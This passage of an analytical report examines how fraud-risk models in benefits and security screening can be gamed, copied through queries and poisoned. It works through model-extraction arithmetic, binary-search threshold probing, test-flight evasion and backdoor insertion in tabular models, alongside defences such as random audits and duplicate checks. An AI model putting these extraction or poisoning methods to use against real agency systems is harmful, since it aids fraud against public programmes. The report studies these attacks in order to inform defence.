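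*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reuses data from experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues on hiring and medical treatment to compare the standard theory with a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. It reports that the psychological model closely matches what participants did. However, the model's four behavioural parameters make it easier to fit to the data, so a good match on two datasets is only modest evidence that it would predict how benefit claimants behave.

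These mistakes probably matter most for people who apply once, since a fraud ring can correct its own by trial and error.

### What decides how much people game a score

None of these studies examines a learned score that a tax, benefit or visa office uses for real decisions. The Colombian and Indonesian scores were official but simpler, and the Kenyan score was learned but was the researchers' own. The studies also measure different things: a share of a budget, a fall in reported televisions and a rise in prediction error. It would be a mistake to apply any of these percentages to a model like DWP's, and the conditions that encouraged or discouraged gaming are a better guide.

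Knowing the formula made a large difference in both Colombia and Kenya. The Kenyan evidence is stronger because the researchers randomly chose who saw the formula, whereas in Colombia something else could have changed when officials received it. But people can also game a score when they know only what the form asks. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions was enough to change what households reported, since it is easy to guess that owning one counts as a sign of wealth. A SIM card is a less obvious sign, which may be why reports of SIM cards did not change. Similarly, a benefit claimant can guess that her stated income matters, but is unlikely to guess that the time of day she files does.

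How hard each field is to change also matters, and outsiders judge this poorly. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different kinds of phone use. Their answers generally overstated how easy the behaviour was to change, and correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured difficulty. Rough guesses can still be useful. In simulations, a rule built on these answers was substantially better than the standard rule for one trait and slightly worse for another.

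Removing every field that people can easily change is a cruder remedy, and simulations with the Kenyan data showed that it discards useful information and can make predictions worse. An agency would do better to reduce the weight on such fields, or to get the information from someone other than the applicant.

No study here varied how thoroughly anyone checked the data, so the evidence on verification is indirect. An Indonesian household could hide a television by not mentioning it, but a Kenyan participant had to make real calls because the app counted them. Data that an agency gets from a bank or an employer are similar to the app's count, because an applicant can change them only by changing the facts or finding someone willing to falsify the record.

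If an agency relies on random checks instead, some gaming will remain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform audit rate deters people who would lose a lot if caught, but not the rest. A few false answers after an audit campaign therefore do not prove that the campaign failed.

Help from other people can spare applicants the effort of manipulating a score. Kenyans who described themselves as skilled with technology found it only about 9 per cent easier to change their phone use than others did. In Colombia, by contrast, an official who knew the formula and had the means to alter a score could move a family across the cut-off without the family doing anything. An auditor who checked that family's assets might find that every answer it gave was true. To find the manipulation, the auditor would have to recalculate the score from the original interview and ask who had changed it.

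## How much can an attacker learn, and does secrecy help?

The Colombian officials had the formula itself, but an outsider usually has to learn a rule by trying things and watching what happens. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) worked out how far this could go against CAPS, the computer system US airports used from 1999 to choose passengers for closer searches.

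### Test flights against a secret profile

CAPS compared each passenger with a profile built from past terrorist plots and flagged the highest scorers on each flight. The government kept the profile secret so that nobody could work around it. But passengers could tell when the system had flagged them, because staff unpacked their bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, realised he was being singled out after staff emptied his hand luggage on one trip after another.

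A terrorist group could therefore evade the system without knowing why it flags some people and not others. The group could send members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide, note who was flagged, and give the real mission to someone who had repeatedly gone unflagged.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 per cent of passengers closely. If it picks them at random, every attacker faces an 8 per cent chance of a close search, whatever the group does. If it picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, a member who is known not to fit the profile faces only the 2 per cent. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search leads to an arrest 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent of the time. Both figures are guesses. The chances of arrest are then:

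- random search: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29 per cent
- profiling, after unlimited test flights: 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26 per cent

The paper gives the difference as four percentage points, but by its own figures it is three. Profiling does better than random search only if it has more than a 6 per cent chance of flagging the person the group finally sends. This weakness appears when a group can choose among its members, and profiling could do far better against someone who has made no test flights. If the profile flagged 60 per cent of such attackers, the same formula would give a 56 per cent chance of arrest.

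No group can make unlimited test flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated groups that made between one and ten. They ran 7,000 attacks for each combination of flights and assumed scores. After four flights without a flag, profiling did worse than random search, and after six the score was useless. A sharper profile made little difference. The real scores were confidential, so the simulation used bell curves. It also assumed that a person's score would stay much the same between the test flights and the attack. That assumption was plausible for CAPS, whose profile probably rarely changed because the Justice Department had to review it, but it is less plausible for a model that an agency retrains often.

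### When a test discourages the attacker

Arnold Barnett, an operations researcher, had doubts of his own about passenger profiling but thought this argument went too far. An attacker who is flagged on a test flight may give up. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, give the example of a lone attacker whom the system has a 60 per cent chance of flagging. Ordinary screening stops 20 per cent of attacks, and the closer search of flagged passengers stops 85 per cent. He will go ahead only if he has at least a 25 per cent chance of success.

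Without a test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41 per cent, so he attacks. If he makes a test flight and the system flags him, he learns that his chance is 15 per cent and abandons the plan. If the system doesn't flag him, he attacks, with an 80 per cent chance of success. The test flight therefore lowers the overall probability of a successful attack from 41 per cent to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32 per cent.

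The result depends on the attacker being alone, at least with these numbers. If two people make test flights and the system rates them independently, the chance that it ignores at least one of them is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent. The probability of a successful attack rises to 0.64 × 0.80 = 51 per cent, so testing helps the attackers again. Martonosi and Barnett say that examples like theirs can be built for groups too. They also question whether groups have an endless supply of members with independent ratings, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected. If the two ratings always matched, the probability of a successful attack would fall back to 32 per cent.

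Deterrence also requires an attacker who minds failing. Someone willing to attack at a 15 per cent chance of success would go ahead after either result of the test flight.

Despite their disagreement, both papers favour better screening of everybody. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculate that if ordinary screening caught 40 per cent of attackers instead of 25, random search would catch about 43 per cent overall. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, with few random searches, an attacker's chance of being stopped is roughly

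p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁)

where p₁ is the detection rate of ordinary screening, p₂ that of the closer search, and C the chance that the profile flags the attacker. In their example, improving both searches by 10 percentage points stops 10 points more attacks, and improving the profile by 10 points stops only 6.5 more. A benefits agency's counterpart to ordinary screening is whatever it checks on every claim, such as identity or income records. Those checks work whether or not the applicant knows about them.

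The deterrent effect applies less well to benefits. A fraud ring that is refused loses only one of its many identities, while an honest person who needs the money may give up.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

A terrorist group needs to find only one person whom the system does not flag, but an attacker who wants to design claims freely needs the rule itself or a good copy of it. How long it takes to copy a model by querying it, known as model extraction, depends mostly on what the model's answers contain.

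Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested extraction on online services that let customers train a model and sell access to its predictions. Most of these services returned a precise probability with each answer. One of the commonest models on offer was logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and a constant, then converts the total into a probability p:

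p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w and x are again the weights and the feature values, and β is the constant. Anyone can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left side is called the log-odds. An attacker who chose x and received p knows everything in this equation except the weights and the constant, so each answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns. With d features there are d weights and one constant, so the attacker needs d + 1 equations, none of which can be derived from the others.

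If the invented agency used a logistic regression on its three features and published the probability for any claim, an attacker could work out the whole model from four test claims.

| Account newness, income mismatch, filing time | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.047 | −3 | The constant is −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | Newness has a weight of 1 − (−3) = 4 |
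| (0, 1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | Mismatch has a weight of 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | Filing time has a weight of 1 |

Rounding the answers to three decimals, as the table does, barely protects the model. An attacker working from the rounded figures would get weights of 4.01, 2.01 and 1.01.

Withholding the probability helps much more. The next table gives the average number of queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed on models they trained themselves from public data.

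| Model | What each answer contains | Average queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probability | 41 | Complete on tested inputs |
| Logistic regression | Yes or no | 827 | Over 99% |
| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Category only | 108,200 | 98 to 99% |

Another method for logistic regression with yes-or-no answers finds points very close to the model's boundary, and it needed about 2,050 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model of people's incomes from Amazon's service with 1,485 queries, which took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. The algebra behind these attacks still holds, although the services have presumably changed in the ten years since.

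### Seven answers, if the agency cooperates

An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers can still find a single threshold quickly. Suppose an applicant at the invented agency can set account newness to any value from 0 to 1, keeps the other two features at 0.6 and 0.5, and learns after each claim whether the agency flagged it. Under the original formula, the agency flags the claim if newness is above 0.44.

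She starts in the middle, at 0.5. The agency flags the claim, so the limit is below 0.5. She tries 0.25, which passes, and then 0.375, which also passes. Each answer halves the range of possible limits. After six answers the range is 1/64 wide, or 1.6 per cent, and after seven it is 1/128, or 0.8 per cent. She then knows that the limit is between 0.4375 and 0.4453.

The search finds the limit for one feature at one setting of the others. Tramèr and colleagues needed 20 to 50 times as many queries to copy a whole linear rule from yes-or-no answers as from exact probabilities. If the same ratio held for the invented formula, which has three weights and a constant, the applicant would need 80 to 200 claims.

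A real agency adds several obstacles. An applicant can't open a bank account with a newness of exactly 0.375, and she may not know how the agency calculates newness. Each claim uses up an identity, and a series of nearly identical claims may attract attention. She also learns only whether the agency paid or refused. It may have paid because the score was low or because a reviewer was lenient, and it may have refused because of an identity check unrelated to the model.

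These mixed signals quickly make the search unreliable. If one answer in ten is misleading, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Submitting each claim three times and taking the majority answer raises it to 82 per cent but requires 21 identities. The search is also slow. If each decision takes two weeks, seven claims in sequence take 14 weeks, and the agency may retrain the model before the last answer arrives.

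A ring could save time by sending 99 claims at once, with newness set to 0.01, 0.02 and so on. At the earlier price of 3 per application, this would cost 297. If the agency paid every claim that the model did not flag, 44 would succeed and, at 15 each, bring in 660. A ring that can do this has little need to know the threshold. Unlike a terrorist's test flight, a successful test claim earns more than it costs, so an agency may be unable to distinguish probing from fraud.

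Agencies can also reveal more than they intend. If an agency pays low-scoring claims the same day and takes longer over flagged ones, applicants can infer from the delay what the model decided, even if no letter mentions a score. Reviewing some low-scoring claims at random, which agencies have other reasons to do, makes the delay a less reliable signal.

Members of the public can also work together to extract a model. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit data through a donation platform to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company. The volunteers were pooling results they already had, so the queries took almost no effort. Secrecy is therefore weakest where many people hold real results and have a reason to share them. Those people may be angry claimants as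 well as members of a fraud ring.

### The Dutch court and the British compromise

The best-known legal test of secrecy concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data from many sources to identify people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the government refused during the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI produced its results. The government did not persuade the court that it had to hide how the risk model worked. Without that information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them.

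The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The government had to stop using the system. Privacy First, a Dutch organisation that took part in the case, notes that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

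The SyRI judgment matters for the argument about secrecy because the court did not simply accept the government's claim that the model had to stay secret. But it provides no evidence on whether claimants would have gamed a published version, because the government stopped using SyRI and nobody could observe how people behaved once they knew the rule.

In Britain, DWP keeps the features of its advances model from the public, but the body that monitors EU citizens' rights has seen confidential material. This kind of inspection doesn't help fraudsters, and an inspector can ask questions that a claimant couldn't. However, the assurance this body received about nationality is weaker evidence than a test, and a claimant who thinks the model misjudged her still can't see which features it used. DWP's published record of the model has too little detail to help anyone game it, so it provides no evidence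 of what fuller disclosure would do.

Agencies differ in how much they disclose about their models. One tax agency interviewed by Veale and colleagues was willing to say which sectors and sizes of business it modelled for fraud, but it kept the weights secret because it feared that publishing them would make them less useful. Several other public bodies have published their models' weights or ranked their variables by importance. These disclosures show that secrecy is a choice. Agencies that withhold such details may have good reasons, but each should have to justify its decision.

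### What a refusal letter teaches

A refusal letter reaches one applicant and concerns her own case, whereas a general publication reaches everyone. Miller thinks these letters are a serious leak, calling each one "a free data point" for criminals who want to copy the model. She advises agencies to limit what the letters reveal about the features that triggered a flag. She accepts that the law requires agencies to give reasons, and she gives no example of a criminal ring using the letters to copy a model.

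Her warning is correct in principle, since a letter can contain much more than "refused". If the invented agency printed the exact score, a ring that knew its own feature values could recover the formula from four letters. If the letter named only the feature that contributed most, the ring would learn which feature to change first but not by how much. How much detail the agency gives therefore matters more than whether it explains its decisions at all.

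What an attacker learns also depends on whether the letter explains why the agency refused the claim or why it chose to review it. DWP's reviewers never see the score, so a letter that gives their reasons can't reveal the model's weights. They might write that the applicant's stated income did not match her employer's records, which an honest applicant needs to know to correct the mistake or appeal. A dishonest applicant learns that the agency checks with employers and may forge better documents next time, but she learns nothing about filing times.

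This separation fails in two situations. The first is when the score alone leads to a refusal, because the score is then the reason and an honest explanation has to describe it. The second is when someone objects to the investigation itself, as the claimants in the SyRI case did. A person whom an agency repeatedly checks and clears never receives a refusal to appeal against, though she may have the best reason of anyone to ask how the model works.

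Revealing less, as Miller advises, would also make it harder for honest people to correct a mistake. A fraud ring that receives a vague letter can learn more by filing more claims, but an applicant who needs money this month cannot.

### When hiding a rule is justified

Officials often defend secrecy by saying that people would game any rule they could see. The legal scholar William Stuntz made this argument about counter-terrorism in 2006, saying it was crazy to debate tactics in public while the people the government hoped to catch were listening. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg accept that gaming is sometimes a real danger but object to citing it against every request for disclosure. They point out that those who do so rarely compare the harm from gaming with the benefits of openness.

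Disclosing a feature does harm only if the feature is loosely tied to what the agency wants to know, people can change it in practice, and their changes make it less informative, which can lead to wrong decisions. The invented agency's features differ in whether they meet these conditions.

| Feature | Tied to whether the claim is true? | Easy to change? | Would changes cause wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
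| Income mismatch | Closely | Only by lying less or correcting a record | Seldom |
| Account newness | Loosely | With money or a long wait | Yes, when a dishonest applicant does it |
| Filing time | Loosely | Yes | Yes, when a dishonest applicant does it |

The agency can safely tell applicants that it compares their stated income with other records, and it gains if they respond by stating their income more accurately. The case for secrecy is strongest for filing time, but that is also the feature the agency could most easily do without. An agency that insists on hiding such a feature may be protecting a poor choice of features. Cofone and Strandburg stress that decision-makers can often choose between keeping a rule secret and building one that is harder to game. Secrecy may be cheaper for decision-makers and also shields them from criticism, so they should not have the final say on whether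 it is needed.

An agency can disclose some details of a model and keep others secret. The discussion site Reddit published its code but withheld a small part that protects its voting system from automated accounts. A benefits agency could publish a model's purpose, data sources, error rates for different groups and most of its features, while keeping the exact weights and threshold secret. Claimants and courts could then question whether a feature belongs in the model, and fraudsters would still have to find the threshold by trial and error.

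Cofone and Strandburg may underestimate gaming through false reporting. They assume that people can rarely falsify the data directly and must therefore change their behaviour, which takes effort. That assumption fits a credit score built from bank records better than a benefit claim, where the applicant supplies much of the data. The Indonesian households, for example, could stop reporting their televisions without selling them. The complexity of learned models, which they expect to make gaming harder, gives no protection when everybody can guess that stating a lower income helps.

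### What secrecy costs the agency

Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can harm the agency, whereas the usual argument is that it harms applicants and benefits the agency. They measure this harm with the price of opacity, the error rate when people respond to their own guess at the rule minus the error rate when they respond to the real one.

The paper's simplest experiment gives each applicant a single score, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Applicants whose original score is above 0 deserve a loan. Raising the score by one point takes one unit of effort, and getting the loan is worth two units, so people will raise their scores by up to two points. A lender that expects this sets the cutoff at 2. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who deserves a loan can reach it, nobody else finds the effort worthwhile, and the lender makes no mistakes.

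Suppose instead that the lender hides the bar, which is 2, and applicants believe it is 1.99. Deserving people with scores between 0 and 1.99 raise their scores to 1.99, and the lender refuses them all. An error of a hundredth of a point therefore makes the lender wrongly refuse about 48 per cent of the population. If applicants believe the bar is 2.01, only deserving people with scores between 0 and 0.01 give up, which is 0.4 per cent of the population. In the experiment, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. As applicants saw more decisions, it levelled off at about 30, even though their guesses were by then almost perfect.

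Secrecy can raise or lower the error rate. In this model, it changes decisions only from favourable to unfavourable. Each change corrects a mistake if the person is undeserving and makes one otherwise. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes, so if the share of people affected is more than twice the open rule's error rate, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections. Below that level, secrecy can lower the error rate.

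Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a US site where individuals lend to each other, to simulate how applicants would respond to a rule designed to withstand gaming. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the hidden rule rejected about half of the deserving borrowers it would have accepted if it had been public.

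Prosper's records also showed which users knew each other, so the researchers could let each applicant learn from the decisions on her own contacts. One woman qualified on her true details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She concluded that she needed to change her data, and was refused because she did. People with few contacts, or unrepresentative ones, suffer most from a hidden rule, and in a benefits system they could include recent arrivals.

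In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, hiding the formula reduced the error of both the standard rule and the robust one. The two studies differ in whether honest people had to act. In Kenya, a participant who did nothing still received roughly the right amount. In the loan simulation, the lender had raised its threshold because it expected deserving borrowers to make an effort, and then hid how much effort they needed. The Kenyan responses were also real, while the simulation calculated the borrowers' responses by assuming they would do whatever seemed worthwhile given their guess about the rule.

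An agency that wants to keep its threshold secret should therefore set it for people who don't change their data. If it makes the rule stricter because it expects gaming, it will penalise honest people for failing to do something it never told them about. The invented agency would at least send the honest newcomer's claim to a reviewer, who could still approve it. An agency that automatically refuses claims based on the score would have no such chance to notice its mistake.

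## Can an attacker reach the training data?

An attacker who cannot find out an agency's current rule may still influence the next one. Agencies retrain their models on past cases, and in a benefits system the applicants supply much of the data in those cases. An attacker's chance of poisoning this data successfully depends mostly on who decides the labels and how many genuine cases resemble the corrupted ones.

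### Choosing records to produce a bad model

In evasion, the attacker changes a claim and the model stays as it is. A poisoner has a harder calculation to make, because every record she adds changes the model, and she needs to know how the changed model will behave. The problem therefore has two levels:

choose P to maximise harm(f), where f is the model that training produces from D and P together

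Here D is the agency's genuine data and P is the set of records the attacker adds. The function harm(f) measures how useful the retrained model is to her, for instance by the share of her future false claims that it scores below the threshold. The agency solves the inner problem when it trains the model, and the attacker solves the outer one. To compare two choices of P, she must either retrain the model herself or predict the result.

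Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to do this for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of cases. Their classifier learned to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as 7 from 1, using only 100 images. The attack worked as follows:

1. Copy a genuine image of a 7 and label it as a 1.
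2. Calculate how a slight change to the copy would alter the retrained classifier's errors on a separate set of images.
3. Make the change that increases the errors fastest, retrain, and repeat until the errors stop rising.

In the runs that the paper illustrates, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Flipping the label of an ordinary image raised it much less. The mislabelled 7 also looked more like a 1 as the attack went on, so a person checking labels might have found the final version less suspicious than the first.

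The attacker in this experiment knew the learning method and all the training data, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They also point out that she chose the label of the image she added. A spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipients mark it as legitimate, and a benefit claimant cannot choose her label either. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that poisoning especially threatens classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use if no one checks all the labels.

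### General damage, single errors and backdoors

An attacker may want a model to make many mistakes, or only the few that benefit her. A backdoor is a planted pattern, called the trigger, that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer wherever the pattern appears. The model behaves normally on all other cases. Label flipping, which changes the labels of existing cases but not their features, can serve any of these goals.

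| Goal | Change to the training data | Effect at the invented agency | Visible in overall accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Wrong labels on many cases | Unreliable scores for everyone | Usually |
| One targeted error | A few wrongly labelled cases that resemble one claim | A low score for that false claim | Hardly |
| Backdoor | Cases that pair the trigger with the label "honest" | A low score for any claim with the trigger | Hardly |

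A model that resists general damage may be very vulnerable to a targeted error. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on handwritten digits with up to 20 per cent of the labels wrong. Logistic regression lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than 1.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, found the opposite order for a targeted attack. Using 30 numerical tables, Alparslan chose cases that a model classified correctly and, for each one, replaced one row of the training data with an exact copy of the case under the wrong label. This reversed 98.7 per cent of the random forest's predictions on the chosen cases and 1.8 per cent of logistic regression's. For CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, the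 figure was 52 per cent.

This is probably because a random forest judges a case by the small group of past cases most like it. Wrong labels scattered through the data rarely form a majority in such a group, but an exact copy of the target is sure to fall in the target's group. Logistic regression fits one formula to all the data, so a single row hardly changes it, but thousands of wrong labels change its predictions for everybody. An agency that wants a model resistant to poisoning therefore has to specify which attack the model should resist. Logistic regression was also the least accurate model in Alparslan's study before any attack.

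The study focused on tabular foundation models, which read labelled cases alongside each new one. Adding one wrongly labelled copy of the new case reversed 53 per cent of correct predictions in one model and 65 per cent in another, and three copies reversed almost all. The models' performance on other cases barely changed. If an agency connected such a model to its live case table, an official with permission to edit the table could insert a copy of a friend's claim marked "honest", wait for the decision and delete the row.

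Alparslan recommends keeping a record of the rows behind each prediction and checking for duplicates of a new case before the model scores it. An exact copy is the easiest version of the attack to catch, and he did not test disguised ones. But the attacker must be able to write both the case and its label, which an insider or intruder could do but hardly any applicant could.

Nassiri and colleagues used network traffic records to compare attackers with different powers. Ten poisoned rows among 2,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in two foundation models. One model then passed 96 per cent of malicious traffic that carried the trigger, and the other passed nearly 100 per cent. The trigger set some features ten standard deviations above their average, so a simple check for impossible values would have stopped it. In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled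 rows the model saw. This did no systematic harm, even when the attacker chose a fifth of the rows.

Flipping 5 per cent of the labels in the same experiments left both models more than 99 per cent accurate. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites a result in which the same proportion of wrong labels cut the share of fraudulent insurance claims that a model caught from 88 to 47 per cent. The difference may be because the network data had equal numbers of harmless and malicious rows, whereas fraud is usually rare. If 300 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, 5 per cent of the labels would be 500, more than the total number of frauds.

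### Halving a risk with 1,000 claims

Suppose the invented agency estimates the risk of each type of claim from the share of past claims of that type it found fraudulent. For one type, it has 1,000 claims on file and found 100 of them fraudulent, so the learned risk is 10 per cent. A ring then adds 1,000 claims of the same type that the agency records as honest. The learned risk falls to 100 / 2,000, or 5 per cent.

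Rare types of claim are much easier to corrupt, because the effect of added records depends on how many genuine ones the agency already holds. If it had 100,000 claims of this type with 10,000 frauds, the same 1,000 additions would lower the risk only from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If it had 50 claims with five frauds, 50 additions would halve the risk.

In the earlier example of a fraud ring, each application cost 3 and each payment brought in 15. If the agency pays all 1,000 false claims without review and records them as honest, the ring spends 3,000 and receives 15,000. It corrupts the training data at a profit, possibly without knowing it.

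Suppose that only investigated claims enter the training data, and the agency investigates one claim in 20, chosen at random. The ring has to file 20,000 claims to get 1,000 of them into the data, at a cost of 60,000. Investigators will also recognise some of those 1,000 as false, which changes the result.

| False claims that investigators recognise | Frauds on file, out of 2,000 | Learned risk |
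|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% |
| 5% | 150 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 10% |
| 80% | 900 | 45% |

The attack helps the ring only if investigators recognise fewer than 10 per cent of the false claims they examine, which is the proportion of frauds among the claims already on file. If they recognise more, the attack raises the scores of the ring's future claims. To be sure of lowering those scores, the ring would have to file truthful claims for people who are entitled to the money, and those people would expect to keep it.

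A fraud ring whose false claims mostly escape investigation is already making money and has little need to poison the training data. Poisoning would help a ring most with the types of claim that the agency usually stops, but the agency records those claims as fraud.

Miller describes a more elaborate plan, in which a fraud network learns that a state will train a model on two years of unemployment claims. During those years, the network files many false claims that look ordinary and a smaller number of legitimate-looking claims with suspicious features, such as new accounts and odd filing times. The false claims that look ordinary would mostly confirm what the model would learn anyway, that ordinary-looking claims tend to be honest. The claims with suspicious features could weaken the link the model learns between new accounts and fraud, if the agency recorded them as honest.

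She also cites research in which corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data did noticeable damage. In a table of 100,000 claims, that would be one record. Alparslan found that one record can reverse a decision about a near-identical case in some models. But it would barely change a risk that the agency calculates from thousands of claims.

If the agency investigates mainly the claims that its old model flagged, a new model trained only on investigated claims learns almost nothing about the rest, including the false claims that the old model missed. Investigating a random sample avoids this, but investigators then have to spend time on many claims that nobody suspects.

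### Labels that come from the agency's own checks

An agency can corrupt its own training data even without an attacker. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent and investigators found half of them. The other 100 would be recorded as honest, so the learned risk of fraud would be 10 per cent instead of 20.

Uneven checking makes this worse. In the next example, two districts have the same amount of fraud, but for historical reasons the agency has investigated one of them five times as heavily. It picks claims at random within each district, and its investigators recognise every false claim they examine.

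| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 10 |
| Learned risk if uninvestigated claims count as honest | 5% | 1% |
| Learned risk from investigated claims only | 10% | 10% |

If uninvestigated claims count as honest, District A looks five times as risky as District B. If the agency then divides next year's 600 investigations in proportion to the learned risk, it will again carry out 500 in A and 100 in B. The new results will match the old ones, and nothing in the data will show that the original difference came from how the agency allocated its investigations. If the agency instead sent all 600 investigations to A, it would soon have no evidence about B.

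Leaving uninvestigated claims out of the training data, which also made poisoning harder, corrects the error in this example. It would not be enough if investigators in District A had picked the most suspicious claims, because the rate among those claims would be higher than in the district as a whole.

Officials who build such models know about the problem. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that the ministry had to use conviction as a stand-in for offending. The police and courts may convict some racial groups more readily, so a model trained on convictions could learn that difference and direct attention to the same groups. The ministry left race out of its models, although an academic had advised using it because it was so predictive. But removing race does not correct the labels, and other features may carry some of the same information.

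### Accidents that look like attacks

The interviews by Veale and colleagues include three cases where ordinary behaviour damaged a model in a way an attacker might have wanted.

In the first case, a mother's regular calls led a police model to associate 10 p.m. with missing children. The researchers compare the effect to an attack on availability. Someone who wanted to tie up officers at a certain hour could have made similar calls on purpose.

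The second was the human-trafficking model that pointed only to car washes. The model learned mostly from one burst of investigation, because the force had hardly any other reports of trafficking. The modeller said that this kind of loop was hard to explain to senior staff. Such a model would help a trafficker who wanted the police to look elsewhere about as much as anything the trafficker could have planned.

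The third case concerned a model that forecast where crime would occur in a large city. Once the police began to act on its forecasts, its accuracy collapsed within the first four weeks of the trial. Patrols had moved crime to other places, so past patterns no longer held where officers went, though the model still predicted crime well where they did not go. The team began retraining it every two or three weeks, adding data on where officers had gone and what they did there. The forecasts had begun to recover by the third update. It was never clear whether criminals were reacting to the patrols or the police had dealt with the easiest cases.

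Nobody could have distinguished these accidents from attacks using the records alone. Someone had to find out who had called, why officers had visited car washes, or where the patrols had been. An agency that stores the source of each case and the reason for each investigation can answer such questions later. The people who collect the data also need to know that a model depends on it. Veale and colleagues note that these people often don't know, and that modellers may not hear when collection practices change.

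None of the three incidents was a proven attack, and neither Miller nor the experimental studies described above report a confirmed case of someone poisoning a public decision system. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because a targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. An agency can look for such an attack by comparing its model's risk estimates with the results of a new random audit. After the ring's 1,000 false claims, the model's risk estimate is 5 per cent, but at least 1,100 of the 2,000 claims on file are false. Even auditors who recognised only half of the false claims would find fraud in more than a quarter of their sample. An audit could still miss a poisoned record aimed at a single case.

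### Data subjects who act together

The 1,000 added claims could also come from honest applicants. Suppose an advice charity helps 1,000 people with an unusual but genuine entitlement to apply, and the agency correctly records them all as honest. The learned risk again falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but this time the new figure is more accurate. Criminals and honest applicants can cause the same change in the data, so a sudden change cannot show whether anyone has done something wrong.

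*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who coordinate their data to influence a model. It calls its approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the participants are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. The group anticipates how the institution will learn, whereas in strategic classification the institution anticipates how people will respond to its rule.

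One of the group's possible goals is to plant a signal, which means teaching the model to link some mark with a favourable label. Technically this is a backdoor. If a proportion α of all the people in the data take part and can change both their features and their labels, then against a perfect learner their success rate is at least

1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α) / α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the mark. Δ measures how strongly those records point to a different label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the label the group wants. The critical mass is the size of the smallest group that can reach a given success rate.

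A group needs far fewer members if its mark is rare in ordinary records. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and the group wants its mark to work 90 per cent of the time. If one ordinary record in 1,000 carries the mark, the formula guarantees success to a group of about 0.5 per cent of the population. If one in ten carries it, the guarantee requires about 33 per cent. Smaller groups may also succeed, because the formula gives only a lower limit on the success rate.

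Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each résumé with computing skills. When participants could alter both the résumé and its label, fewer than 100 participants were enough for near-perfect success. When they could alter only the résumé, a few hundred were enough. In that version, people added the mark only if they already had the label the group wanted to link to it.

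Benefit claimants are limited to that version because they cannot choose their labels. If honest clients of an advice charity all described their rent in the same unusual words, a model trained on the text might learn to treat those words as a sign of honesty. Anyone, including a fraud ring, could then copy them. If the model received only the amount of rent, the words could not affect it.

Groups can also try to make a model ignore a feature, which researchers call erasing a signal. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds the goal of breaking an existing link between a mark and a label, and examines what a group can work out in advance from its members' pooled data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes other researchers' work on a minority group that relabels its own data to make a model's decisions fairer. It also warns that users may have no control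 over what a system trains on. This is true of most claimants.

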